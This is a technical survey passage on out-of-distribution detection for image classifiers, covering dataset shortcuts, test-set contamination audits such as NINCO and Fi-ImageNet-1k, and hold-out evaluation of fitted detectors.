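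In the last two cases, the number of training images needed can be bounded in advance only if the known data also occupy a region of limited size.

When a fixed gap separates known from unknown images, the learner can accept every image within distance $\tau$ of a training image. No unknown image lies that close to a known one, so the learner never accepts an unknown image, and it rejects fewer known images as the training set grows. This rule is very similar to the nearest-neighbour detector.

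By the same argument, close unknowns require many more training images. The images have to cover the known region so densely that almost every new known image lies within $\tau$ of one of them. In a space with $m$ dimensions, halving $\tau$ can multiply the number of images required by about $2^m$, which is 1,024 for 10 dimensions. 59 pictures per species cover very little of such a space. This isn't a forecast for any bird dataset, though, because real features probably vary in fewer directions than their nominal number suggests, and practical detectors make further assumptions about their shape.

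Fang and colleagues also consider a more realistic setting with only a finite number of possible known distributions, as when researchers work with a fixed list of datasets. If the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable in this setting exactly when, for each known distribution, a single classifier can be nearly as good as possible on the known images and on every permitted kind of unknown image at once. They conclude that detection can succeed on images when the unknowns clearly differ from the known classes in both content and style, which is how they describe far-OOD, but they don't expect any one method to work everywhere.

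Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed partly because common benchmarks have favourable properties, such as a clear separation between known and unknown data. If they are right, a detector should be able to tell CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, and its success there is little evidence that it will work on data without that separation.

### How often do close unknowns look the same?

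The theory convincingly explains how an unknown class that closely resembles a known one can defeat every post-hoc detector. If a new species and a known one produce the same features, any score computed from those features, whatever its formula, must be the same for both. Even when the features differ, a detector may give too much weight to the wrong ones.

We can't tell from these results how often this happens in a given dataset. The learnability theorems require success against every permitted unknown distribution, including ones that may never occur in practice. The experiments with dogs and cats show that complete overlap can occur, but those classes were chosen to show it. The scatter ratio is easy to measure on known classes, but it doesn't show where the unknown classes lie.

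In the MixOE experiments, the same detector and type of network rejected 56% of held-out cars but only 21% of held-out aircraft. Both datasets consist of close variants of one kind of vehicle, and the theory does not predict which would be harder, or by how much.

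## Tests of whether detectors recognise the dataset instead of the new class

A detector can do well on a small benchmark without detecting new classes, because the covariate shift between two datasets can be enough to separate their images.

Suppose all the photographs of a classifier's known bird species come from one slightly blurry camera, and all the photographs of unknown species come from a sharp one. A detector that measures only blur would have an AUROC of 100%, but it would accept as known any unknown species photographed with the blurry camera.

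In *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2020) objected that the scenes, house numbers and noise in the standard benchmarks differ so much from CIFAR-10 in their low-level statistics that a detector can tell them apart by those statistics alone. Tiny ImageNet is a less obvious case because, like CIFAR-10, it shows objects. But every collection has quirks that come from how people gathered and selected its images, and Ahmed and Courville suspected that researchers were only getting better at detecting those quirks. They reported that "very trivial baselines" do reasonably well on the existing tests. This shows that a detector can get a good result without recognising new classes, though established detectors may not work that way.

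"Detecting Semantic Anomalies" (Ahmed and Courville, 2020) recommends holding out each class of a dataset in turn, so that the held-out images come from the same source as the training images. For fine-grained tests, it proposes five groups of ImageNet classes: 12 hounds, 10 cars, 9 snakes, 6 spiders and 6 fungi, with about 1,300 training images per class. Repeating the test with different held-out classes also makes the result less dependent on the quirks of a single split.

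Holding out classes doesn't remove every shortcut. For example, a classifier whose training data include only one furry animal can identify it by its fur and ignore its shape. It would then fail to flag a differently shaped furry animal as new, even if the photographs came from the same camera.

### Generative models that preferred the wrong dataset

Some of the clearest early evidence came from generative models, which learn how probable an image is without class labels. One would expect such a model to give unfamiliar images a lower probability, or likelihood, than images similar to its training images.

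Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that detecting unfamiliar images by their low likelihood fails for two of the standard dataset pairs. Models trained on Fashion-MNIST's clothing images gave MNIST's digits a higher likelihood than the clothing, and models trained on CIFAR-10 did the same with SVHN's house numbers. When the models were trained on the digits or house numbers instead, the likelihoods came out in the expected order, so a researcher who tested only those pairs would have concluded that the method worked.

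In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-based Generative Models*, Serrà and colleagues (2019) attributed the reversals to image complexity. A house number on a smooth wall is easier to predict pixel by pixel than a photograph of a frog among leaves, so even a model trained without house numbers assigns it a high likelihood. They estimated complexity with an ordinary image compressor and corrected the likelihood for it.

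Suppose the model needs 10,000 bits to encode the frog and 6,000 for the house number. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so the house number looks more familiar. But if a general-purpose compressor needs 14,000 bits for the frog and 7,000 for the house number, the model saves 4,000 bits on the frog and only 1,000 on the house number. Judged by bits saved, the frog is correctly the more familiar image.

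Ren and colleagues (2019) argued in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the background can dominate an image's likelihood, which combines evidence from all the pixels. In many images, most pixels show background. Images of digits contain more black pixels than images of shirts, so a model that has learned to predict black pixels will assign digits a high likelihood. To correct for this, they trained a second model on randomly altered images, which lose much of the object but keep the general statistics of the background, and compared the two models' likelihoods.

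The two explanations overlap, since a plain background also makes an image simple. Both explain the asymmetry between the pairs. But they concern generative models, and a classifier's confidence could behave quite differently.

### Testing on a third dataset

*Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) introduces OD-test, a test designed to catch detectors that learn the difference between two particular datasets. Researchers fit the detector on a known dataset and an unknown one, then test it on new images from the known dataset and on a second unknown dataset. For instance, a detector might learn to separate MNIST digits from clothing and then be tested with typed letters in place of the clothing.

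Fitting a score such as the MSP only means choosing a threshold. At the other extreme, Shafaei and colleagues trained a whole network to classify images as known or unknown. They evaluated each method on 308 combinations of datasets, with equal numbers of known and unknown images, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They also removed classes that appeared in both the known and unknown data.

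The network was almost perfect on new images from the two datasets it had learned, but its average accuracy fell to 68% on the third. If it still accepted nearly all the known images, which come from a dataset it had learned, it must have rejected only about 36% of the unknown ones.

ODIN was the best method, but its average accuracy on the larger and more varied images was below 80%. Simple methods did surprisingly well on the smallest images. Comparing an image's raw pixels with those of the nearest training image was more accurate on average than thresholding the MSP. An autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds each image, achieved near-perfect accuracy on MNIST when badly rebuilt images were counted as unknown. Neither method uses the class labels. On more complex images, the accuracy of the pixel comparison was close to chance.

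Shafaei and colleagues also tested PixelCNN++, a generative model, and found it worse than guessing in some settings, which fits the likelihood reversals.

OD-test measures accuracy at a fixed threshold, so some of the drop in accuracy on the third dataset may come from a badly placed threshold rather than a worse ranking of the images. Still, the network's fall from near-perfect accuracy to 68% is strong evidence that testing on the same pair of datasets can be misleading, at least for detectors fitted to unknown images.

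### Sorting the test images by what they show

CIFAR-10 has a class for dogs, and Tiny ImageNet includes golden retrievers and Chihuahuas. If every Tiny ImageNet image counts as unknown, a perfect detector has to accept CIFAR-10's dogs and reject Tiny ImageNet's. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) noticed this overlap. In *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, they built a benchmark that counts images of known classes as known even when they come from the "unknown" dataset, so a detector that recognises datasets should fail on it.

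One group of researchers selected the Tiny ImageNet categories that match CIFAR-10 classes, then searched the remaining images by hand for objects from those classes. They relabelled 1,207 of the 10,000 test images as known and left 8,793 as unknown. They did the same for other sources of unknowns, including Places365, where they relabelled 1,305 of 36,500 images.

The table shows results for CIFAR-10 against Tiny ImageNet, using networks that the detectors' developers released. MCD trains two classifiers to differ as much as possible on auxiliary images.

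| Detector | FPR95, split by dataset | FPR95, split by content | AUROC, split by dataset | AUROC, split by content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 0.5% | 55.0% | 99.8% | 88.8% |
| Energy | 1.6% | 50.6% | 99.5% | 90.4% |
| MCD | 0.01% | 68.6% | 99.9% | 88.9% |

A detector that recognised only the dataset would rank every CIFAR-10 image above every Tiny ImageNet image and order the Tiny ImageNet images at random. There are now 11,207 known images. To accept 95% of them, the detector must accept all 10,000 from CIFAR-10 and about 647 of the 1,207 from Tiny ImageNet, or 54%. Since it can't tell the known Tiny ImageNet images from the unknown ones, it also accepts about 54% of the unknowns. The measured values for ODIN and the energy score are close to this.

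The AUROC values are more puzzling, because the same hypothetical detector would have an AUROC of about 95%, but all three real ones are at 89 or 90%. For ODIN and MCD, changing the labels alone couldn't lower the AUROC quite this far, even if every relabelled image ranked below every unknown one. Something else probably changed between the two tests, perhaps how the images were resized. The comparison therefore supports the shortcut explanation, but the whole drop can't be attributed to sorting the images by content.

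Yang and colleagues also proposed a training method, UDG, which clusters unlabelled images together with the labelled ones. If more than 80% of a cluster belongs to one known class, its unlabelled images join that class, and the classifier is trained to be unconfident about the rest. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, UDG had an average FPR95 of 36% over six sets of test images, compared with 50% for the energy score and 51% for ordinary outlier exposure. But its unlabelled images were the training images of Tiny ImageNet, whose test images made up one of the six sets, so some of the improvement could come from training on the same collection.

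### New classes from ImageNet's own source

The other way to remove the shortcut is to take the unknown images from the same source as the known ones. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024) does this for the thousand classes of ImageNet-1k. It takes its unknown images from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes those classes and was gathered in the same way.

The researchers removed every category that contains, or is contained in, a known class. They also removed living things, because the category tree mixes biological groups with everyday ones. "Herbivore", for example, isn't linked to the known class of cattle even though it includes pictures of cattle. They then spent 20 hours choosing categories that people can tell apart from the known ones, and 6 more hours removing mislabelled images. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images from 637 classes.

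They tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives the average AUROC in per cent. In the first two columns of numbers, the known images are ordinary ImageNet photographs. In the last column, the known images are from ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in other forms, such as paintings and sculptures. The unknown images in that column are again from ImageNet-OOD.

| Detector | OpenImage-O as unknowns | ImageNet-OOD as unknowns | ImageNet-R as known images |
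|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 36.3 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 35.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 37.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0 | 59.3 | 36.9 |

(ASH-B and ReAct modify the network's activations before computing a score. Max-Cosine is a version of the maximum logit that ignores the length of the feature vector.)

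On OpenImage-O, whose photographs come from another source, ASH-B beat the MSP by 5.5 points and ViM beat it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM's advantage disappeared and ASH-B fell slightly behind. The best detector, Max-Cosine, was only 0.9 points ahead of the MSP.

The change of source may not explain all of this. The new classes in ImageNet-OOD could also be closer in meaning to the known classes than those in OpenImage-O are, and the MSP itself lost almost 5 points. Yang and colleagues therefore compared changes of class and changes of style at equal distances from the training data. They divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by each image's distance from its nearest ImageNet image, measured in the features of a separate network trained without labels on other photographs. At similar distances, ViM, ReAct and the energy score were better at flagging known objects in an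 unusual style (ImageNet-R) than new objects in a familiar style (ImageNet-OOD).

The right-hand column of the table supports the same conclusion. The energy score had an AUROC of 39%, which means that in 61% of pairs it rated a photograph of a new class as more familiar than a picture of a known class in an unusual style. All nine detectors were below 50%, and the MSP was the least affected.

Another experiment ran the detectors on ResNet-50 networks with random weights. These networks haven't learned any classes, so the detectors should do no better or worse than guessing. On ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 50%, the level of guessing. But the detectors rated heavily blurred ImageNet photographs as unknown and noisy ones as known, so they were reacting to the images' appearance.

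Even the small gain of the maximum logit is doubtful. Yang and colleagues looked at which images changed rank and found that the maximum logit rated new classes about as familiar as the MSP did, and was slightly worse on correctly classified known images. Its advantage came from giving higher scores to known images that the classifier had misclassified. This counts as better detection of new classes because those images belong to known classes, but the detector doesn't find more of the unknown images.

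ImageNet-OOD excludes living things, so it leaves out the species that matter in many fine-grained tasks. Tests on the MixOE splits partly fill this gap. On aircraft, for example, ViM again lost its advantage over the MSP when the unknown classes came from the same collection as the known ones.

### Outlier exposure on larger datasets

Wang and colleagues tested the two kinds of shift separately, using the Semantic Shift Benchmark for new classes and ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C for changes in appearance. ImageNet-C is a set of ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage. With an ordinary classifier, the maximum logit separated normal ImageNet photographs from ImageNet-R with an AUROC of 86.7%, but from the hard new classes with an AUROC of only 75.1%.

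They also trained a ResNet-18 on four CIFAR-10 classes and recorded the largest activation at each stage, to see where in the network unknown images begin to differ from known ones. The early stages responded to the six held-out classes much as they did to the known classes, and differences appeared only later. Activations for house numbers clearly differed from the start. Since the early stages mostly respond to edges and textures, a detector could flag house numbers without using anything the network had learned about objects.

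Their results for outlier exposure show how much recognising the dataset can distort a comparison of methods. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, outlier exposure raised the MSP's average AUROC on six other datasets from 93.4% to 98.6%. On held-out classes of Tiny ImageNet, AUROC fell from 79.8% to 78.7%. On the easier held-out classes of CIFAR-10, it rose from 91.8% to 96.3%, so the method's success doesn't come only from recognising other datasets.

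For the larger tests, Wang and colleagues took auxiliary images from either Places or YFCC15M, a collection of 15 million web photographs. The table shows the maximum logit's AUROC, in per cent, on the hard unknown classes.

| Auxiliary images | ImageNet | CUB-200 (birds) | Stanford Cars | FGVC-Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1 | 79.3 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| Places | 75.6 | 73.8 | 78.7 | 79.2 |
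| YFCC15M | 72.6 | 70.3 | 71.3 | 66.6 |

Outlier exposure made detection worse on all three fine-grained datasets, and the broader set of auxiliary images worsened it most. Overlap between the auxiliary and test images had helped on the small benchmarks, but it is much harder to arrange here because the auxiliary images would have to resemble every new class a large classifier might be given.

### Holding out the whole unknown dataset

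Outlier exposure uses unknown images to train the classifier. Other methods leave the classifier unchanged and use unknown images to adjust the detector, by tuning a constant, weighting several scores or learning which direction in feature space separates known from unknown. *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) measures how much of the improvement from such adjustments remains when the unknowns come from another dataset. The paper is a preprint from October 2026, so other researchers have had very little time to check it.

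They compare two ways of testing the same fitting method. Let $T$ be the collection of unknown datasets in a benchmark and $t$ one of them. They divide the known evaluation images into halves $A$ and $B$, and the images of $t$ into halves $t_a$ and $t_b$. In the within protocol, which is the usual kind of check, they fit the detector on $A$ and $t_a$. In the hold-out protocol, they fit it on $A$ and the first halves of all the other unknown datasets. Both protocols then test on $B$ and $t_b$:

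$$w(t) = \text{AUROC}\big(\hat{s}_{A \cup t_a} \mid B, t_b\big), \qquad h(t) = \text{AUROC}\big(\hat{s}_{A \cup \bigcup_{u \neq t} u_a} \mid B, t_b\big)$$

where $\hat{s}_X$ is the score fitted on the images $X$. They call the average gap the inflation:

$$I = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \big(w(t) - h(t)\big)$$

Neither protocol tests on an image used for fitting, so memorising individual images would not help. Both use the same known images. The gap between them shows only what the detector gains from being fitted on other images from the dataset it is tested on.

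Suppose the unknown datasets are house numbers, textures and scenes, and the detector is being tested on house numbers. The within protocol fits the detector on half of the house numbers and tests it on the other half. The hold-out protocol fits it on textures and scenes but uses the same test half. If the detector has learned something general about unfamiliar images, the two results should be close.

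Lee and Kang used 11 published ImageNet classifiers with OpenOOD's five unknown datasets, and six types of network trained on CIFAR-100 with six unknown datasets. As a baseline they designed VarRatio, a score with nothing to tune. With $d_c$ as the squared Mahalanobis distance from an image to class $c$, it is

$$S_{\text{VarRatio}}(x) = \log \min_c d_c(x) - \log \operatorname{Var}_c\, d_c(x)$$

and, unlike most scores here, it is higher for unknown images. A known image should lie close to one class and much further from others, which makes the minimum small and the variance large.

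The table shows average AUROC in per cent.

| What is fitted on unknown images | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| One constant, chosen on the designated validation set | 89.4 | 89.4 | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| One constant, chosen on the dataset used for testing | 89.9 | 89.4 | 82.3 | 80.8 |
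| Linear weights for 13 summary scores | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| Linear weights for all features | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

A linear fit on all the features reaches an AUROC of 98.9% on the ImageNet benchmark, but this falls to 91.7% when the unknown dataset is held out. Its improvement over VarRatio shrinks from 9.8 points to 2.5. On CIFAR-100, an improvement of 13.7 points becomes a loss of 6.1, so the detector would have been better without any unknown images.

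The practical effect is clearer in FPR95. On ImageNet, the linear fit accepts 5% of unknown images in the within protocol, but 35% when the dataset is held out. On CIFAR-100, it accepts 26% and 80%.

The exception is the choice of a single constant, which sets how much weight the variance of the class distances gets relative to the smallest distance. OpenOOD designates one unknown dataset for such tuning, and researchers then use the same constant on every test set. Lee and Kang found essentially no inflation from this on either benchmark. But the designated datasets, OpenImage-O for ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR-100, are among the test sets, so this is not a completely separate check. The tuning also achieved little, since the result was within 0.3 points of VarRatio, which needs no tuning.

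Fitting more parameters doesn't explain the inflation. Lee and Kang replaced the linear weights for the 13 summary scores with increasingly large networks, with up to 540,000 parameters. On ImageNet, AUROC rose from 92.1% to 93.4% under the within protocol, while held-out AUROC fell from 90.2% to 89.8%.

The inflation depended much more on whether the detector could identify which known classes an image was close to. A linear fit used the distances from an image to all the classes, either in a fixed class order or sorted from smallest to largest. Both lists contain the same numbers, but sorting hides which distance belongs to which class. The inflation was 3.1 points on ImageNet and 6.8 on CIFAR-100 with sorted distances, and 8.3 and 16.8 with the fixed class order. A detector given the class order can learn, for example, that images in one unknown dataset tend to lie near particular known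 classes, which doesn't help with a dataset whose images lie near other classes.

For linear scores, they also derive a formula for the loss. Let $\Delta_t$ be the difference between the average features of unknown dataset $t$ and those of the known images, and let $\theta_t$ be the angle between $\Delta_t$ and the average difference for the other unknown datasets. (The covariance of the features determines how lengths and angles are measured.) The loss in separation is

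$$d_{\text{within}} - d_{\text{held out}} = \lVert \Delta_t \rVert\,(1 - \cos\theta_t)$$

where $d$ is the separation from the simple normal model used earlier. If all the unknown datasets differ from the known images in the same direction, $\cos\theta_t$ is 1 and there is no loss. If $\Delta_t$ has length 3 and lies at 60 degrees to the others, the separation falls from 3 to 1.5 and AUROC falls from 98% to 86%. Across 274 combinations of classifier and input on ImageNet, the predicted and measured losses had a rank correlation of 0.97. The formula assumes that known and unknown features have the same covariance, so it describes the neural networks only by analogy.

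Fitting on more unknown datasets reduced the problem but didn't remove it. With the unsorted distances on CIFAR-100, the inflation fell from 25.9 points when the hold-out protocol used one other dataset to 16.8 when it used all five. The inflation was still falling, so more datasets might reduce it further.

"Dataset identity" can include the unknown classes themselves as well as cameras and backgrounds. Lee and Kang split each unknown dataset by image, so both halves can show the same unknown classes, and a detector could learn what those classes look like. This probably matters for SSB-hard, where the linear fit on all features lost 15.1 points, the most of any ImageNet test set. SSB-hard comes from the same wider collection as ImageNet, so its images should have few distinctive photographic traits. Learning the classes and learning photographic traits both stop helping when the unknowns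 come from somewhere else, but only the second is the kind of shortcut Ahmed and Courville suspected.

The study also provides little evidence about detectors that never use unknown images, such as the MSP. They can't gain from exposure to the test dataset, although its style may still affect their scores, as it did in the ImageNet-OOD experiments. Neither benchmark is fine-grained.

### When a change in appearance should trigger a warning

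However, users sometimes want a detector to flag covariate shift. Wang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose vision system learned to recognise other vehicles by day. The system may recognise vehicles less reliably at night, even though they are still of familiar kinds, so a warning would be useful.

Ahmed and Courville take the opposite view for most realistic settings. They want a classifier to cope with a new camera or compression artefacts, and a detector to flag only changes in content that matter for the task. A bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a system that classifies rooms, but not for one that recognises furniture.

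The reply holds only when the change in appearance makes the classifier less accurate. In an example from the ImageNet-OOD study, a classifier correctly identified an ostrich with nearly 100% confidence, and a zoomed-in version of the same photograph with 98%. ViM rated the original as more familiar than over 99% of the images of new classes, but the zoomed-in version as more familiar than only 62% of them. A threshold strict enough to reject more than 62% of those images would also have rejected the zoomed-in ostrich, even though the classifier identified it correctly.

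A strong reaction to appearance does not seem to be mainly a useful warning of errors, because detectors that reacted more strongly than the MSP were worse at finding errors in a test by Yang and colleagues. The detectors had to reject misclassified images of known classes and all images of new classes. When the known images were the artworks and other renditions of ImageNet-R, the MSP had an AUROC of 76%. The other eight detectors ranged from 48% to 72%, although nearly all of them had reacted more strongly to the change of style.

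A safety system for a car may therefore need to detect both new objects and harmful changes in appearance, but a good result on a mixture of the two doesn't show that it can detect either one reliably. The reply is weaker for a fixed camera that photographs birds at a feeder. A new species would appear against the same background, through the same lens and at the same resolution as the known ones, so a detector that relies on differences in those features would have no basis for flagging it.

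## Audits of the test images: are the unknowns really unknown?

Taking unknown images from the same source as the known ones stops a detector from simply recognising the dataset, but it also makes it more likely that some "unknown" images show a known class. Anyone can tell a house number from a frog, but researchers may need an expert to confirm that a sparrow labelled unknown isn't a similar species on the classifier's list. Some photographs don't show enough detail for even an expert to decide.

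Known and unknown labels can also overlap. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, found a test set for ImageNet that included rainbow lorikeets as unknowns, although "lorikeet" is one of the thousand known classes. They call this categorical contamination, because the whole category belongs among the known classes. In incidental contamination, the category is unknown but a known object also appears in the picture, such as an aeroplane in a photograph of the sky. Incidental contamination probably depends more on the number of known classes than on how similar they are, since a thousand classes cover many of the things that appear in the background of photographs.

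### What contamination does to a score

Let $c$ be the share of "unknown" test images that show a known class, $a$ the share of those images that a detector accepts, and $f$ the share of truly unknown images that it accepts. Then

$$\text{measured FPR95} = c\,a + (1-c)\,f$$

If $c$ is 20% and a perfect detector accepts every image that shows a known object, its measured FPR95 is 20%, although it has made no mistakes. A detector that also accepts some truly unknown images has a higher FPR95. Contamination also lowers AUROC. If the contaminated images score like other known images, a fifth of the comparisons between known and "unknown" images are decided by chance, so even a perfect detector's AUROC can't exceed 90%.

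Contamination can also reverse a ranking. Suppose detector A accepts 10% of truly unknown images and 95% of contaminated ones, while detector B accepts 20% of truly unknown images and only 50% of contaminated ones, because it misses objects in the background. A is better on both kinds of image, but its measured FPR95 is higher than B's when 20% of the test images are contaminated (27% against 26%) and when 50% are (52.5% against 35%).

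### Known objects in the ImageNet test sets

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein looked through 400 random images from each of eleven test sets used as unknowns for ImageNet. They counted an image as contaminated if it showed an object from any known class, even in the background, and ignored unclear cases. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues later tested a strong classifier, EVA02-L, on both the full sets and the cleaned samples in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026). The table combines the two studies. Each FPR95 comes from the best of 21 post-hoc detectors on those images, so the figures are somewhat optimistic.

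| Test set | Content | Contaminated | FPR95, full set | FPR95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | scenes | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species | wild species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| SSB-easy | other ImageNet categories | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB-hard | other ImageNet categories | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| COOD | other ImageNet categories | 38.2% | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | other ImageNet categories | 32.1% | 48.2% | 35.7% |
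| 360OpenSet | categories from an older ImageNet | 26.9% | 11.9% | 7.2% |
| Textures | close-ups of patterns | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet-O | images that misled a classifier | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| OpenImage-O | assorted web photographs | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| iNaturalist plants | plant species | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

(ImageNet-1K-OOD is not the ImageNet-OOD of Yang and colleagues.)

Contamination has causes other than similarity to the known classes. Places, a set of scenes, was the most contaminated, partly because its categories included hayfields and cornfields, and ImageNet has classes for hay and corn. SSB-easy was also more contaminated than SSB-hard, although Vaze and colleagues had chosen SSB-easy's categories to be further from the known ones.

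This hid much of the effect that the two SSB sets were built to measure. FPR95 was only 3 points higher for the hard unknowns than for the easy ones on the full sets, but 17 points higher on the cleaned samples. Those samples have only 151 and 208 images, but a gap of that size is very unlikely to be chance. On ImageNet, close unknowns are therefore harder to detect, relative to distant ones, than the original comparison suggested.

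A measured FPR95 can be lower than the contamination rate if a detector rejects images that show known objects. On Places, for example, nearly 60% of the images contained a known object, but the best detector accepted only 25% of all the images, so it must have rejected more than half of the contaminated ones. These rejections are mistakes if the system has to find every known object in a scene, but they may be correct if it only has to identify the main subject.

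### NINCO and the conclusions that changed

Bitterwolf and colleagues built their own test set, NINCO, and checked every image themselves instead of hiring annotators. They chose 64 categories, more than half of them from collections of species photographs, and researched each one to make sure it fell outside every known class. Because a thousand classes are hard to keep in mind, they displayed a classifier's top five predictions beside each image. They removed doubtful images and any in which an object from a known class was even partly visible, which left 5,879.

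Their first conclusion was that many detectors work better than researchers had thought. On Species, more than 85% of the images that a strong detector had supposedly accepted by mistake contained known objects.

The differences between detectors also grew after cleaning. With a vision transformer, removing the contaminated images from Species improved FPR95 by 33.2% for Mahalanobis distance and 25.6% for the MSP. Contamination had hurt the stronger detector more, as with detectors A and B above. In one image, a vision transformer recognised oranges behind a flying fox, an unknown animal, and accepted it. A weaker ResNet-50 misclassified it as a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that the detector rejected it. The original test counted the acceptance as an error and the rejection as a success.

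No detector was clearly best on the clean images, however. Mahalanobis distance was the best detector with one pretrained transformer, but other detectors often beat it with other networks. Only a few scores, mainly cosine similarity measures and a variant called relative Mahalanobis distance, beat the MSP fairly consistently across networks. The maximum logit had a lower average FPR95 than the MSP on the transformer, but most of its advantage came from the easier categories, and the two were about equal on the hardest ones.

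Even the best combination of network and detector accepted most images from some of those categories as known, including 98% of Galápagos fur seals, 91% of cat-faced spiders and 84% of doughnuts. These resemble ImageNet's classes for sea lions, barn spiders and bagels. Contamination therefore explains much of the poor performance on the older test sets, but not why detectors fail on close unknowns.

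### Unknown images inside ImageNet's validation set

Unknown images can also come from labelling mistakes in a dataset. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, which researchers normally use as the known images. They concluded that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the images showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed no object from the thousand classes.

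In September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues, from the same research group in Prague, followed up 2,597 images that the annotators had not assigned to any class. Two people examined each image independently. They had a description from a language model (GPT-5.4), the results of a reverse image search, the original label, the known classes that a vision-language model ranked closest, and a list of classes that people often confuse with the original one. If they disagreed, a third person joined them, and all three had to agree. An image counted as unknown only if it showed something they could name that was outside the thousand classes.

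| Verdict in the first relabelling | Images | Verified unknown | Showed a known class | Could not be settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ImageNet class | 474 | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| Uncertain | 2,123 | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 | 962 | 980 |

Of the 2,597 images that trained annotators had confidently placed outside ImageNet, at least 37% showed a known class, almost as many as were verified to be unknown. Using all 2,597 as unknowns would have contaminated the test.

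The 655 verified images form the Fi-ImageNet-1k test set and show 522 different things. Rozumnyi and colleagues describe 358 of them as fine-grained, meaning that the object is closely related to the class on its original label, such as a black-footed cat labelled as a lynx. The rest include a cloudy sky labelled "wool" and a pattern of hexagons labelled "honeycomb".

With EVA02-L and the best detector for each test set, FPR95 was 1.2% on iNaturalist plants, 16.9% on NINCO and 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. The lowest FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k among 29 other classifiers was 64.4%. With EVA02-L, the MSP's FPR95 was 70.5%, only 5.5 points higher than that of the best of the 21 detectors. The test has just 655 images, so the standard error is almost 2 points. This is too large to rank the leading detectors reliably, but sampling error can't explain the difference from NINCO.

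Fi-ImageNet-1k and the full ImageNet-1K-OOD set differ much less in AUROC (84.2% and 83.3%) than in FPR95 (65.0% and 48.2%).

### A hard tail, not typical unknowns

The unknown images in Fi-ImageNet-1k are much more deceptive than unknown images chosen at random, because they had already misled people. Each one entered ImageNet because a search for a known class returned it and people then confirmed the label. Later annotators failed to assign it to a class. Detectors miss two in three of these images, but that doesn't mean they usually miss so many unknowns.

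This selection matters even for images that are not close relatives of their original class. With vision-language models and the MCM score, average FPR95 was 75.6% on these images and 83.1% on the fine-grained ones, compared with 60.9% on NINCO, so similarity between categories can't explain all of the difficulty. If one unknown image in ten were as hard as those in Fi-ImageNet-1k and the rest were like NINCO's, EVA02-L would have an overall FPR95 of about 22%.

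The training images came from the same collection process, so they probably contain similar mistakes. If some of the training pictures labelled "wool" show clouds, a classifier can learn from them to accept a cloudy sky. Mislabelled training images can't be the whole explanation, because vision-language models that never trained on ImageNet's labels did no better when given only the known class names. The best of them had an FPR95 of 71.8%.

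Still, the set has an advantage over most others because its known and unknown images came through the same process, so a detector gains little from recognising which collection an image came from. But Rozumnyi and colleagues planned to release the images only after their paper was accepted, so other researchers could not check the verdicts when the paper appeared.

### Giving the detector the right names

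Rozumnyi and colleagues then asked whether vision-language models fail on these images because they can't see the difference or because they lack the right words. They ran NegLabel with several different lists of extra names, called negative labels. Its score is

$$S_{\text{NegLabel}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{c} e^{\cos(x,\,t_c)/\tau}}{\sum_{c} e^{\cos(x,\,t_c)/\tau} + \sum_{m} e^{\cos(x,\,\hat{t}_m)/\tau}}$$

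where $t_c$ are the known names, $\hat{t}_m$ the negative ones, and $\tau$ is 0.01. Suppose a photograph of a black-footed cat has a similarity of 0.25 to "lynx" and 0.27 to its true name. With only those two names in the formula, the score is 0.12, and the detector rejects the image. If the closest name on the negative list has a similarity of only 0.23, the score is 0.88, and the detector probably accepts it.

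The table gives FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k for different lists. The first row shows the best of seven scores that use no negative labels. EOE, in the third row, uses a slightly different formula.

| Negative labels | Average of eight models | SigLIP2-g |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 71.8% |
| 5,000 words from WordNet | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| 500 categories suggested by a language model (EOE) | 70.2% | 64.6% |
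| 20 look-alikes for each known class, suggested by GPT-5.4 | 58.6% | 51.3% |
| The true names of the 522 unknown categories | 13.8% | 6.0% |

Which list did better again depended on the unknowns. On iNaturalist plants, the average FPR95 was 1.2% with the WordNet words and 40.4% with the look-alikes, the reverse of their order here.

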